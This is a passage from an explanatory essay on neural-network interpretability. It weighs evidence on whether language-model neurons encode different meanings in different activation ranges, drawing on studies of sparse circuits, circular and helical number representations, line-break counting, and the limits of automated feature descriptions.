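Later work on language models found instead that a few strong activations account for most of the model's behavior. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verbs such as "is" and "are". The model's preference for the right verb barely changed when they left about 200 feed-forward neurons active as usual and fixed the others at their averages. They needed about as many units with sparse autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse partly because they used the coordinates of a layer's output, which mix the contributions of all its neurons. Circuits built from those coordinates were about 100 times as large.

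Tigges and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, tested the effect of removing weaker activations from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on ordinary text. The model is a mixture of experts, so each feed-forward layer is divided into groups of neurons called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The chosen experts in each layer have 4,096 neurons in total. Of these, the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations for each token and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.

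The rise could have been larger. If the activations followed a bell curve around zero, and the output vectors had equal lengths and random directions, the strongest 7.8% would provide only about 38% of the squared length of what these neurons add to the residual stream. So either the real activations are concentrated in far fewer neurons than a bell curve would imply, or later layers make little use of much of what the weakly activated neurons add.

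The same pattern appears within single neurons. According to Tigges and colleagues, most of a neuron's influence on later layers comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Values around zero are by far the most common but have the least influence. Similarly, activations near zero had no specific meaning in the image units without ReLU.

However, this is not evidence against range codes, because a value in the middle of a neuron's scale can be among its strongest 3%. Suppose the recipe neuron is near 0 on 98% of tokens, at 0.3 on the 1% that come from recipes and at 0.8 on the 1% that come from tax law. The recipe activations lie between the 98th and 99th percentiles, even though 0.3 is less than half of 0.8. Cammarata notes that researchers can measure strength either by percentile or as a fraction of the strongest activation, and is wary of imposing one standard on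 all neurons. The deletion experiment also ranks neurons against each other, so whether it deletes an activation of 0.3 depends on how active the other neurons are on that token.

The average loss can also hide damage to particular abilities. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring a sparsified model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations. These occur when a gated neuron's gate sum and plain sum are both negative, which makes the activation positive. The activation is usually small because SiLU never falls below about −0.28. Some fairly weak activations may therefore matter more for reasoning than the rise in loss suggests.

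How many weak activations a model can lose also depends on the model. In a study of 23 open models, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that every token passes through all the neurons in a layer. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%. The share fell with size in all four dense families, but the number of neurons rose:

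| Dense family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The 7.8% figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is also lower than a full count would give, because Tigges and colleagues left a shared expert that processes every token untouched. When inneratom-ai included that expert's neurons, the share kept was about 18%. When they ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss. The largest Gemma 3 model still needs nearly twice that share.

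This is a serious objection to the view that only a handful of neurons matter on any token. It also means that moderate activations contribute more in dense models than the Goodfire result suggests. But they could contribute by pushing weakly in the same direction as strong activations, so their larger contribution isn't evidence that they have a separate role.

### Several roles for one neuron

Tigges and colleagues also studied what strong activations do. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive its activation and which later neurons use its output, and they call this small network a subcircuit. A neuron's subcircuit can differ from one text to another, so they grouped similar ones into clusters, which they call modes. A mode is a role within the network rather than a topic, so texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same job in all of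 them.

Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The others had only a few important modes, although Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do serve unrelated purposes.

This is better evidence against widespread range codes than the deletion results. The recipe neuron would have two modes, because some later neurons should respond to recipes and others to tax law. Both modes could easily lie within the strong activations that matter most. If such neurons were common, a search should often find two important modes in the same neuron.

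A neuron with several modes doesn't necessarily have a range code, because the network can use other neurons to tell its meanings apart. Tigges and colleagues report a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare tornado mode. The invented circuit below shows how later neurons could separate two such meanings. The Colorado neuron has activation a, and a second neuron that responds to severe weather has activation b.

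| Text | a | b | Tornado reader: ReLU(a + b − 1) | Colorado reader: ReLU(a − b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado travel guide | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tornado report | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hailstorm report | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first neuron has the same activation for Colorado and for tornadoes, yet the readers' outputs distinguish the two. Neither reader's output falls as *a* rises.

Now suppose tornado reports give the first neuron an activation of only 0.5. The tornado reader then outputs 0.5 and the Colorado reader outputs 0. A plot of the neuron's activations would show tornadoes in the middle and Colorado at the top, just as in a range code. But if we lower a from 1 to 0.5 on the travel guide, the tornado reader stays at 0 and the Colorado reader's output drops to 0.5, so the network responds as it would to a weaker case of Colorado, not to a tornado report.

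Tigges and colleagues distinguish a neuron's modes by how it interacts with other components, and this circuit works through such interactions. Their definition also allows a range code, since a later neuron that responded only to middle activations would be interacting with the first in a distinct way. To separate the two explanations, one would have to change a neuron's activation from the usual level of one mode to that of another without changing its neighbours' activations.

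In a mixture of experts, the router may separate some meanings even earlier. A neuron that never receives tokens about tax law doesn't have to distinguish them from tokens about recipes. The strongest activations of expert neurons tend to fall on few distinct tokens, which makes the neurons look selective. But inneratom-ai found that, in two such models, grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective as grouping them by the router's choices. It's unclear how far this applies to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

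### A role for each sign

The evidence that the network uses activations differently is much stronger for their sign than for their level. Cammarata studied another model, Qwen3-32B, and estimates that about 90% of poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. If each neuron has two poles, at least 80% of neurons have no more than one main job per sign, however the exceptions are distributed.

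These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation is included. Including weak activations mostly adds related subjects, such as other voyages for the Titanic neuron, and seldom makes a neuron unintelligible. Some of that neuron's activations seemed unrelated because the analysis tool examined only the preceding text, when the relevant word was the next one, "boat". An apparent second meaning at a lower activation level can therefore be the same meaning, with its evidence outside the text the tool examined.

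Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures to recursive generalization, a process of growth during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" might conclude that the neuron combines two unrelated things. Such a chain is a range code only if it also meets the use condition.

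In research for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens to interpret what a neuron adds to the residual stream. They tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Studying outputs matters because a description of what activates a neuron can leave out what the neuron promotes. For example, the automated description of what activates the neuron that promotes "John" through its negative pole doesn't mention John.

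A neuron's output vector, w, has the same direction at every positive activation. If 0.3w signals recipes to later layers and 0.8w signals tax law, inspecting w won't reveal where one range ends and the other begins. A neuron with this kind of range code also wouldn't contribute both concepts at once, so it could pass this check despite having two meanings.

The experiments that moved outputs between layers are more informative. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. In a range code, particular later neurons give the output its separate meanings by decoding the middle of the scale. An output inserted after those neurons would bypass them and should often lose one of its meanings. The stability therefore suggests that most neurons don't rely on such decoders, though a model could contain a few exceptions.

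In related experiments, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by the texts that activate them most and by what they contribute to the output, then used the neurons' output vectors to steer the model. This worked about as well as trained steering methods, which supports a graded use of these vectors. However, selecting neurons by their strongest activations would favour those with a clear meaning at high activation levels.

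Other work examines negative values of a neuron's weighted sum, before the nonlinear function. In models with gated neurons, this sum is the gate sum. Many interpretability methods still treat neurons with negative sums as inactive, as they would be under ReLU, but GELU and SiLU let some of the negative signal through. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) challenges this practice.

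*Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* reports an experiment that set only the negative sums to zero in a small set of "Wasserstein neurons", whose sums are distributed far from a bell curve. Prediction of ordinary text and performance on two grammar tests both became much worse. The same deletion in many more ordinary neurons, including a set chosen to cause an equal loss in general prediction, left grammar largely intact but did more harm than the original deletion on other kinds of task. The experiment is direct evidence that models use negative sums, and the controls rule out general damage as the explanation for the loss of grammar.

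The shape of SiLU also creates a small exception to the idea that a neuron has only one response per sign. As the gate sum falls below zero, SiLU's output becomes negative, reaches its lowest point when the sum is about −1.3, and then returns towards zero. For a plain sum of 1.5, the activation changes as follows:

| Gate sum | SiLU of the gate sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 2.64 |
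| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.3 | −0.28 | −0.42 |
| −3 | −0.14 | −0.21 |
| −8 | −0.003 | −0.004 |

Gate sums around −1.3 reverse the neuron's push, while very negative ones leave almost no push. If the gate sum depended mainly on one earlier neuron's activation, the push would reverse noticeably only in a middle range of that activation. Every SiLU neuron could therefore act as a weak range detector. The grammar experiment doesn't show whether models use neurons this way, because it removed moderately and strongly negative sums together.

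### Are networks "already clean"?

The studies by Goodfire and Anthropic are part of a broader dispute that began with Cammarata's essay. Cammarata argues that networks never needed untangling, because researchers misread the classic examples of superposition. One example is a circuit in the image model InceptionV1, where a car feature appeared to be spread over several dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah had thought that later neurons would recover the car feature from this combination, but Cammarata re-examined the circuit and found that no later neuron uses it. They had inferred that the network used the combination because it encoded the car, and it is easy to make the same inference about range codes.

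Cammarata also retrained versions of the model with newer architectural features but the same size and training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. When Cammarata varied the model's size by a factor of 300, neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of particular kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated ones. If this holds generally, a shortage of neurons is a weaker reason to expect range codes than it seems, because a network can use fewer neurons by making coarser distinctions.

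Other researchers were more sceptical, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a major update to the overall state of interpretability. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and said it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

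All three objections are about how much readable neurons would help us understand a whole model. Even if every pole had one clear role, the model could still be incomprehensible, because its behaviour depends on how hundreds of thousands of neurons work together. The objections therefore give no particular support to range codes.

Goodfire's later work left most predictions unexplained. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly work together. They used ten million prompts to find the groups and another ten million to test them. A group counted as explaining part of a prediction if removing it changed the prediction substantially, but keeping it and removing nearly all the other neurons in the same layers did not. Groups of up to 128 neurons explained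 the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the test prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. This may be because most computations involve too many neurons for this method, or because the search missed some groups.

Six neurons together make the model continue the article "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. The model still did this on most such prompts when it kept only these six of the 86,016 neurons in their layers, plus four that are active on many kinds of text. Removing any one of the six had almost no effect, because the others did the same job. This redundancy makes it harder to test whether a neuron's activation range carries meaning. If several neurons support the same concept, moving one out of its range may not visibly change the output, even if later layers respond to the range.

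The choice of text is another weak point. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the Goodfire studies but argues that an account of what neurons do should also make correct predictions in unfamiliar situations. It proposes testing such an account on gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. This matters for range codes because a second meaning in the middle of a neuron's scale might appear only on unusual text, and one that occurs once in a million tokens would be easy to miss in an ordinary sample.

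### Beyond deletion

Attribution methods, which estimate each neuron's importance, can also hide a range code. Shilov and colleagues multiply a neuron's activation by the slope of the predicted token's log-probability, then take the absolute value. The simple recipe detector, a − 2 · ReLU(a − 0.3), has a slope of 1 at an activation of 0.2 and −1 at 0.4. If the prediction followed the detector's output, the products would be 0.2 and −0.4, but their absolute values are 0.2 and 0.4. The neuron's importance then seems to rise steadily with its activation, even though its effect reverses above 0.3.

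Arora and colleagues used a different score, computed by replacing the model's nonlinear functions with linear ones that match them on the current text. This is a good way to find neurons that matter on that text, but it can't show how a later neuron would respond at another activation level. They also tested the selected neurons in the original model by fixing the remaining ones at their averages, but they didn't vary any neuron's activation across its range.

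Tigges and colleagues had a language model predict a neuron's activations from a written description, then replaced the real values with the predictions where the neuron was strongly active. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from deleting the neuron. If small differences between strong activations changed their meaning, imprecise predictions should often have fallen in the wrong range and repaired much less. The result is evidence against meanings that change between narrow ranges of activation, but the predictions could still work well for a neuron with two widely separated ranges that mean different things.

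Tigges and colleagues also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. This suggests that adding more of the described content keeps raising the activation, as in a graded code. But the test covers only very strong activations, and it shows what causes them, not how the network uses them.

Current evidence suggests that the sign of an activation often matters to later layers, and that an activation tends to have less influence as it approaches zero. Neither finding requires a range code, because the activation multiplies a fixed output vector, so changing the sign reverses the result's direction and weakening the activation shortens it. None of these results comes from raising a neuron's activation from the middle of its scale to the top and checking whether a concept's effect disappears.

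## How do networks represent ordered quantities?

If trained networks use range codes at all, they are most likely to use them for ordered quantities, such as numbers, dates and positions in a line of text. These fit naturally on one scale, whereas there is no particular reason for a network to put recipes and tax law on one. If a neuron's activation were proportional to the number of characters so far in a line, "between 40 and 50 characters" would be a middle range of that activation, and detecting it would require a range code. Overlapping concepts wouldn't be a problem, because a line can't be 45 and 70 characters long at the same point.

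The networks that researchers have studied closely mostly represent an ordered quantity along a curve in several dimensions, where a single cut-off can pick out a middle range of values.

### Bending the line

Let a be the number of characters in tens, and suppose the residual stream contains both a and a² in separate directions. A later neuron can then compute the weighted sum 9a − a²:

| a | a² | 9a − a² |
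|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 18 |
| 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 4.5 | 20.25 | 20.25 |
| 5 | 25 | 20 |
| 6 | 36 | 18 |

The sum exceeds 20 only when a is between 4 and 5, so an ordinary cut-off at 20 detects 40 to 50 characters. The points (a, a²) lie on a parabola, and a straight line separates the part the neuron detects from the rest. For a range from l to u, the weighted sum is (l + u)a − a² and the cut-off is lu. The attention lookup in which every token carries j and j² uses the same curve.

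The network still needs a nonlinear step to produce a². A gated neuron can do this roughly, because it multiplies two weighted sums. If both sums equal a, its output is 3.5 for a = 2, 15.7 for a = 4 and 35.9 for a = 6. The ReLU detector for recipes also bends the line, by combining a with ReLU(a − 0.3). But that bend only helps with ranges around 0.3, and detecting each of ten evenly spaced values would require eight such bends. The parabola requires one extra dimension and perhaps one gated neuron, after which any later neuron can detect any single range.

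The limit is precision, because a detector for the value c computes 2ca − a², which is only 1 higher at a = c than at a = c ± 1. With 150 positions, a² reaches 22,500, so a difference of 1 is easily lost. A circle keeps every point the same distance from the centre, but 150 points on it are very close together. If the radius is 1, a position's projection onto its own direction is 1, and its neighbours' projections onto that direction are 0.9991.

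With more dimensions, a network can separate neighbouring positions more widely. Suppose it uses three circles, which take six dimensions, and the quantity goes once around the first, five times around the second and 25 times around the third. If the circles are equally large and the total length is again 1, neighbouring positions have a dot product of 0.83, and no other pair has a higher one. That is 0.17 below a position's dot product with itself, a gap about 200 times as wide as on a single circle. Giving each position its own direction would widen the gap to 1 but take 150 dimensions.

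### Counting characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found such a curve in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied how the model predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. Tokens don't include their lengths, so the model has to count the characters in the current line, work out the width from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

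A linear probe on the stream after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, explaining 98.5% of the variance. A curve can pass this test as well as a single straight scale can. On the parabola, for instance, the first coordinate is exactly a. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the stream for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting path, and capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions.

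They also searched a large dictionary of features, similar to a sparse autoencoder's, and found ten that each cover a stretch of the path. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Two features are active for most character counts, and features for higher counts cover wider stretches. The dictionary detects each feature with one weighted sum and one cut-off, which can isolate a middle stretch only if the path curves. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports features with similar hill-shaped responses in open models.

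The model uses this path. Deleting the six dimensions at one early layer hurt predictions of line breaks much more than predictions of other tokens. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, replacing the average state for that count with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line, even when the edit was confined to the six dimensions. This experiment alone doesn't rule out a range code, because the edit also moves the count along any straight axis within those dimensions. The way the model compares the count with the line width is better evidence.

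Attention heads compare the character count, carried by the current token, with the line width, carried by the last newline. A head scores an earlier token by multiplying weighted sums from the current token with weighted sums from the earlier one. If the count and width are positions on a circle, the head can rotate the count by a fixed amount and measure how well it lines up with the width. On a straight scale, their product would be a poor guide to how close the end of the line is. The table below uses an invented circle with 2° per character and a rotation of five characters.

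| Count | Line width | Characters left | Product on a straight scale | Match on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 20 | 1,500 | 0.87 |
| 45 | 50 | 5 | 2,250 | 1 |
| 45 | 80 | 35 | 3,600 | 0.5 |
| 75 | 80 | 5 | 6,000 | 1 |

The product is higher with 35 characters left on a wide line than with five left on a narrow one. The match on the circle is highest with five characters left, whatever the width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate the curve in this way, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. (With the help of a constant signal, a head could also subtract one straight scale from the other. But that score would only rise as the end approached, whereas these heads respond most at a particular distance from it.)

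A single attention head isn't enough to determine how many characters are left, because its output is nearly the same for 5 as for 17. Other heads rotate the curve by different amounts, so their outputs change most over other ranges. Together, the heads' outputs form a new curve, mostly in two dimensions, that represents the number of characters left.

Near the end of the model, the number of characters left and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular directions, with only moderate curvature. The model must determine which of the two is larger, and a weighted sum with one cut-off can do that. Such a cut-off predicted real line breaks with an AUROC of 91%. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that less curvature is enough here because there are fewer values to tell apart. The lower curvature also makes geometric sense, since comparing two quantities doesn't require the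 network to isolate a middle range of values.

Attention heads also produce the curve for the character count. Each of five important heads in the first layer has an output that lies almost along a straight line. But each head attends to the previous newline for a different number of tokens before it spreads its attention over the text, so their outputs change over different parts of the line of text. Adding these outputs together gives a curve. The five heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and including the second layer's heads, for a total of 11, raises it to 0.97.

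The count can also be wrong. The string "@@" marks positions in listings of code changes. When the researchers inserted it into ordinary prose, it drew the attention of some of these heads away from the newline, and the model got worse at predicting the line break, although the line length had not changed. Harding's account requires this kind of misrepresentation.

### Circles for days and months

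In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped similar sparse autoencoder features and looked at the shapes they formed together. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

As in the earlier example of eight topics on a circle, each day has its own direction, so a single cut-off can pick out Wednesday even though Wednesday is in the middle of the working week.

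To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly and 125 of 144 about months. They then moved the named day to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything else in that token's state with an average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole state with one from a question that named the new day. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 of the questions about days and 10 of those about months correctly.

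Feucht and colleagues later found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving around the circle of months. When they copied the relevant part of the model's state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model usually answered "February". Copying in the other direction often made it answer "14". This is compatible with the earlier result, because Engels and colleagues edited the day or month named in the question, before the addition takes place. The model can use the circle to identify the month in the question even if it does the calculation elsewhere.

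In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether points between two days on the weekday circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" shifts Monday towards Tuesday. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times shifted a day by at most 6.3°, though neighbouring days are 44–60° apart, and phrases unrelated to time caused similar shifts. Moving Wednesday halfway to a neighbouring day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

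The circle thus seems to consist of seven separate states rather than a continuous scale. This doesn't affect reading out a single day, because each day still has its own direction. Gupta and colleagues also found that uncertainty between two days moves the state along one day's direction towards the centre, rather than around the circle towards the other day. The distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller when a text gave both days equal weight than when it clearly indicated one. So the state's direction encodes the day, and its distance from the centre is a graded code for something like certainty. If the days were instead encoded as levels on a single scale, a weaker signal for Thursday could be mistaken for Tuesday.

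### A helix for numbers

Numbers have a more elaborate curve. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three language models as they added numbers from 0 to 99. They describe the representation of a number a with nine coordinates. One is a itself, and the others are four pairs:

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair of coordinates places the numbers on a circle that repeats every T steps. Together with the straight coordinate, these circles form a kind of helix. The circle with T = 10 gives the last digit, and the one with T = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

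To check that the helix contains what the model needs, the researchers gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's state with a fitted version of the right one. They measured how much this raised the score of the right answer:

| What they inserted for the first number | Rise in the right answer's score |
|---|---|
| Its actual state | 8.34 |
| Helix (9 coordinates) | 7.21 |
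| Circles without the straight coordinate | 6.83 |
| The 9 directions with the most variance | 6.13 |
| Polynomial (a, a², a³ and so on, 9 terms) | 3.09 |

Most of the effect comes from the circles, and the straight coordinate adds little. The polynomial fits what GPT-J uses much less well, although it is also a curve and a cut-off could in principle pick out any stretch of it. The helix isn't a complete account of numbers either, since for multiplying by 1.5 it did clearly worse than the nine directions with the most variance (5.16 against 6.65).

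In an appendix, Kantamneni and Tegmark tested a straight line as the alternative. They fitted the line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers, with an R² of 0.997, and added numbers by adding their positions on it. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. A line that fits this closely can still be too imprecise to tell one number from the next. If the unexplained 0.3% of the variance is error in reading the number, the typical error is about 1.6.

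The helix separates neighbouring numbers far better. If its four circles were equally large, the match with a number's own direction would fall by 72% for the next number but by only 5% for a number ten away, because only one of the circles distinguishes numbers that are ten apart. GPT-J's mistakes fit this pattern. Its wrong answers are ten too low 46% of the time and ten too high 28% of the time.

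Individual neurons read from the helix. When Kantamneni and Tegmark kept about 1% of GPT-J's neurons and fixed the rest at their averages, the model still solved 80% of the problems. The weighted sums entering the neurons they kept mostly follow the same four periods. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes other neurons that respond to an interval of results, and *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives an example that responds to results from 900 to 999. A neuron that responds to an interval of its input doesn't necessarily have a range code.

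### Units tuned to a number of objects

Units that respond most to a middle quantity first attracted attention in vision networks. In 2019, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder found that some units in a network trained only to recognize objects respond most to a particular number of dots. Neuroscientists had already found similar cells in monkeys. *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) showed that such units also appear when an image network's weights are randomly shuffled, so number tuning by itself is not evidence that a network has learned to count.

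There is better evidence that networks use their representation of zero. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (Nasr and Nieder, 2021) describes units that respond most to empty images and less as the number of objects grows. Removing these units harmed the network's judgements of zero specifically. But zero is at the end of the scale, so detecting it requires only a threshold on activation, not a range.

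*Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* summarizes an explanation for units that prefer a middle number. They can arise as weighted sums of units whose activity rises with the number of objects and units whose activity falls. An invented example shows how:

| Objects | Rising unit | Falling unit | Sum | ReLU(sum − 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
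| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Neither of the first two units has a range code, since the later unit responds more strongly whenever either of them rises. Both units level off, so their activations together trace a curve, and a cut-off can isolate the middle of that curve. If both changed at a constant rate, the five points would lie on a straight line, and no weighted sum of their activations could be highest at three.

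### When one neuron follows the quantity

Some neurons track an ordered quantity on their own. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) examined 17 language models with up to 72 billion parameters. In every model, the activation of the best neuron predicted the size of a number on new examples, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.98.

The response shapes the researchers found depended on how they chose the neurons. Ranking neurons by linear correlation found only those whose activation steadily rises or falls with the number. A method that also allowed peaks found that every model has neurons that respond most strongly to a middle number, although these were rare or absent among the best 30 in the Qwen models. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, many of these neurons responded similarly to "17" and "seventeen", so they don't just detect particular digits.

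Neurons whose activation rises steadily with the number are the natural candidates for a range code, but Wu and colleagues did not test how later layers use them. If the numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 99, even a correlation of 0.98 between activation and number leaves a typical error of about 6 in estimating the number. Such a neuron could distinguish small numbers from medium and large ones, but not 45 from 46.

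In another case, we know how the quantity was read because the researchers built the readout. Stoianov and Zorzi trained a network to reconstruct images with up to 32 objects. According to *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*, the responses of some of its units steadily rose or fell as the number of objects increased. *Probabilistic Models and Generative Neural Networks* explains that a linear layer, trained afterwards, compared numbers using the network's internal representation. A graded code and a cut-off are enough to decide whether one number is larger than another.

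The release-date neuron in Llama-2-7b is the closest known case to a range code. However, its effect on the predicted decade could come from competition in the final softmax, which would not require a later neuron that detects a middle range.

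## What would interpretability methods miss if neurons used ranges?

If a trained network did contain a recipe neuron, most standard methods would lead a researcher to label it a tax-law neuron. Suppose again that it outputs 0 on 98% of tokens, 0.3 on the 1% from recipes and 0.8 on the 1% from tax law, and that it meets both the encoding and use conditions.

### Top examples and descriptions

The quickest way to interpret a neuron is to list the texts that activate it most. If tax law activates the recipe neuron more strongly than recipes do, and ten million tokens include 100,000 from tax law, even the top 10,000 would contain no recipes. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) warn that many neurons with several meanings appear to have one if researchers look only at top examples. They therefore divided the range from zero to each neuron's or feature's maximum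 activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled texts from all of them. If the recipe neuron's activations varied a little around their typical values, recipes would fill about three of these intervals. Scoring the samples by hand is slow, and the study's one annotator scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and sparse autoencoder features.

Researchers now usually have a language model write the description from texts that activate the neuron. A second model then uses the description to predict where the neuron is active. Suppose the description is just "tax law", and the second model recognizes tax law perfectly. If each topic always produced its typical activation, the description would get these scores:

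| Texts in the test | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tax law and inactive texts | AUROC | 100% |
| All active texts and inactive texts | AUROC | 75% |
| A random sample of all texts | Correlation | 0.94 |
| Equal shares of ordinary text, recipes and tax law | Rank correlation | 0.87 |

The description leaves out half of the texts that activate the neuron, yet none of these scores would alarm a researcher. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests descriptions against random inactive texts. For the most important features in one model, the average AUROC was between 55% and 74%, depending on the type of autoencoder and on which language model wrote the descriptions. A description of the recipe neuron that left out recipes entirely could score higher.

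Random sampling doesn't solve the problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) acknowledges that mixing top examples with random ones makes the test easier, and treats random texts alone as the real test of a description. But most random texts don't activate a rare feature at all, and among those that do, the largest activations dominate the correlation, so "tax law" still scores 0.94. Sample size matters too. The pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) collects activations from ten million tokens, so a meaning that occurs once in a million tokens would appear only about ten times.

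A better description, "recipes and tax law", would score 100% on both AUROC tests. However, it would make the neuron look like an ordinary polysemantic one, because a test that compares active texts with inactive ones doesn't check whether the two topics activate the neuron at different levels.

Tigges and colleagues report that their descriptions distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. If half of a neuron's active passages were recipes and half were tax law, a description that mentioned only tax law would be right 75% of the time. This suggests that few neurons have a large second meaning that the descriptions omit, provided the test covered moderate activations as well as the strongest ones.

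### Weak activations of learned features

A sparse autoencoder computes the strength f of each feature from the model's state x:

f = ReLU(e · x + c)

Here e contains the weights that detect the feature, and c is a learned constant. To reconstruct the state, the autoencoder multiplies each strength by the feature's fixed direction, so one feature with direction w can reproduce both the recipe signal, 0.3w, and the tax-law signal, 0.8w. A second feature in the same direction would not make the reconstruction more accurate. Each strength also depends on one weighted sum and one cut-off, so no feature that uses only this neuron can be active for recipes alone. For example, ReLU(0.5 − a) is active for recipes and inactive for tax law, but it is also active on ordinary text, where a is 0. To pick out recipes alone, the autoencoder would need information from elsewhere in the model's state. Without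 it, the autoencoder would probably produce a "tax law" feature that is weakly active on recipes, because its training penalizes features that are active on most texts.

Real features match their descriptions less well when they are weakly active. Bricken and colleagues examined a feature for Arabic script in a one-layer transformer. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate this feature. Arabic's share is 25% among the weakest activations and 98% among activations above 5. Even 25% is about 190 times Arabic's share of the training tokens, so the weak activations still carry information about Arabic.

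Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found the same pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model. For each of four features, they had another model rate how well the text behind about 1,000 activations matched the feature's description, from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched well, and weak ones less so. The Golden Gate Bridge feature seemed to activate weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

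Templeton and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. A weak activation may express low confidence or a looser relation to the concept. The autoencoder may separate features imperfectly, other features may interfere, or the description may be slightly wrong. A range code is another possibility, but the rating scale can't detect it, because a recipe and a random scrap of text would both get a 0 for "tax law". To tell a second concept from noise, researchers would have to write a separate description for the middle activations and check whether it predicts them. Templeton and colleagues' examples mostly seem loosely related to the main concept, which points to a graded code, but they chose these four features because they were easy to interpret.

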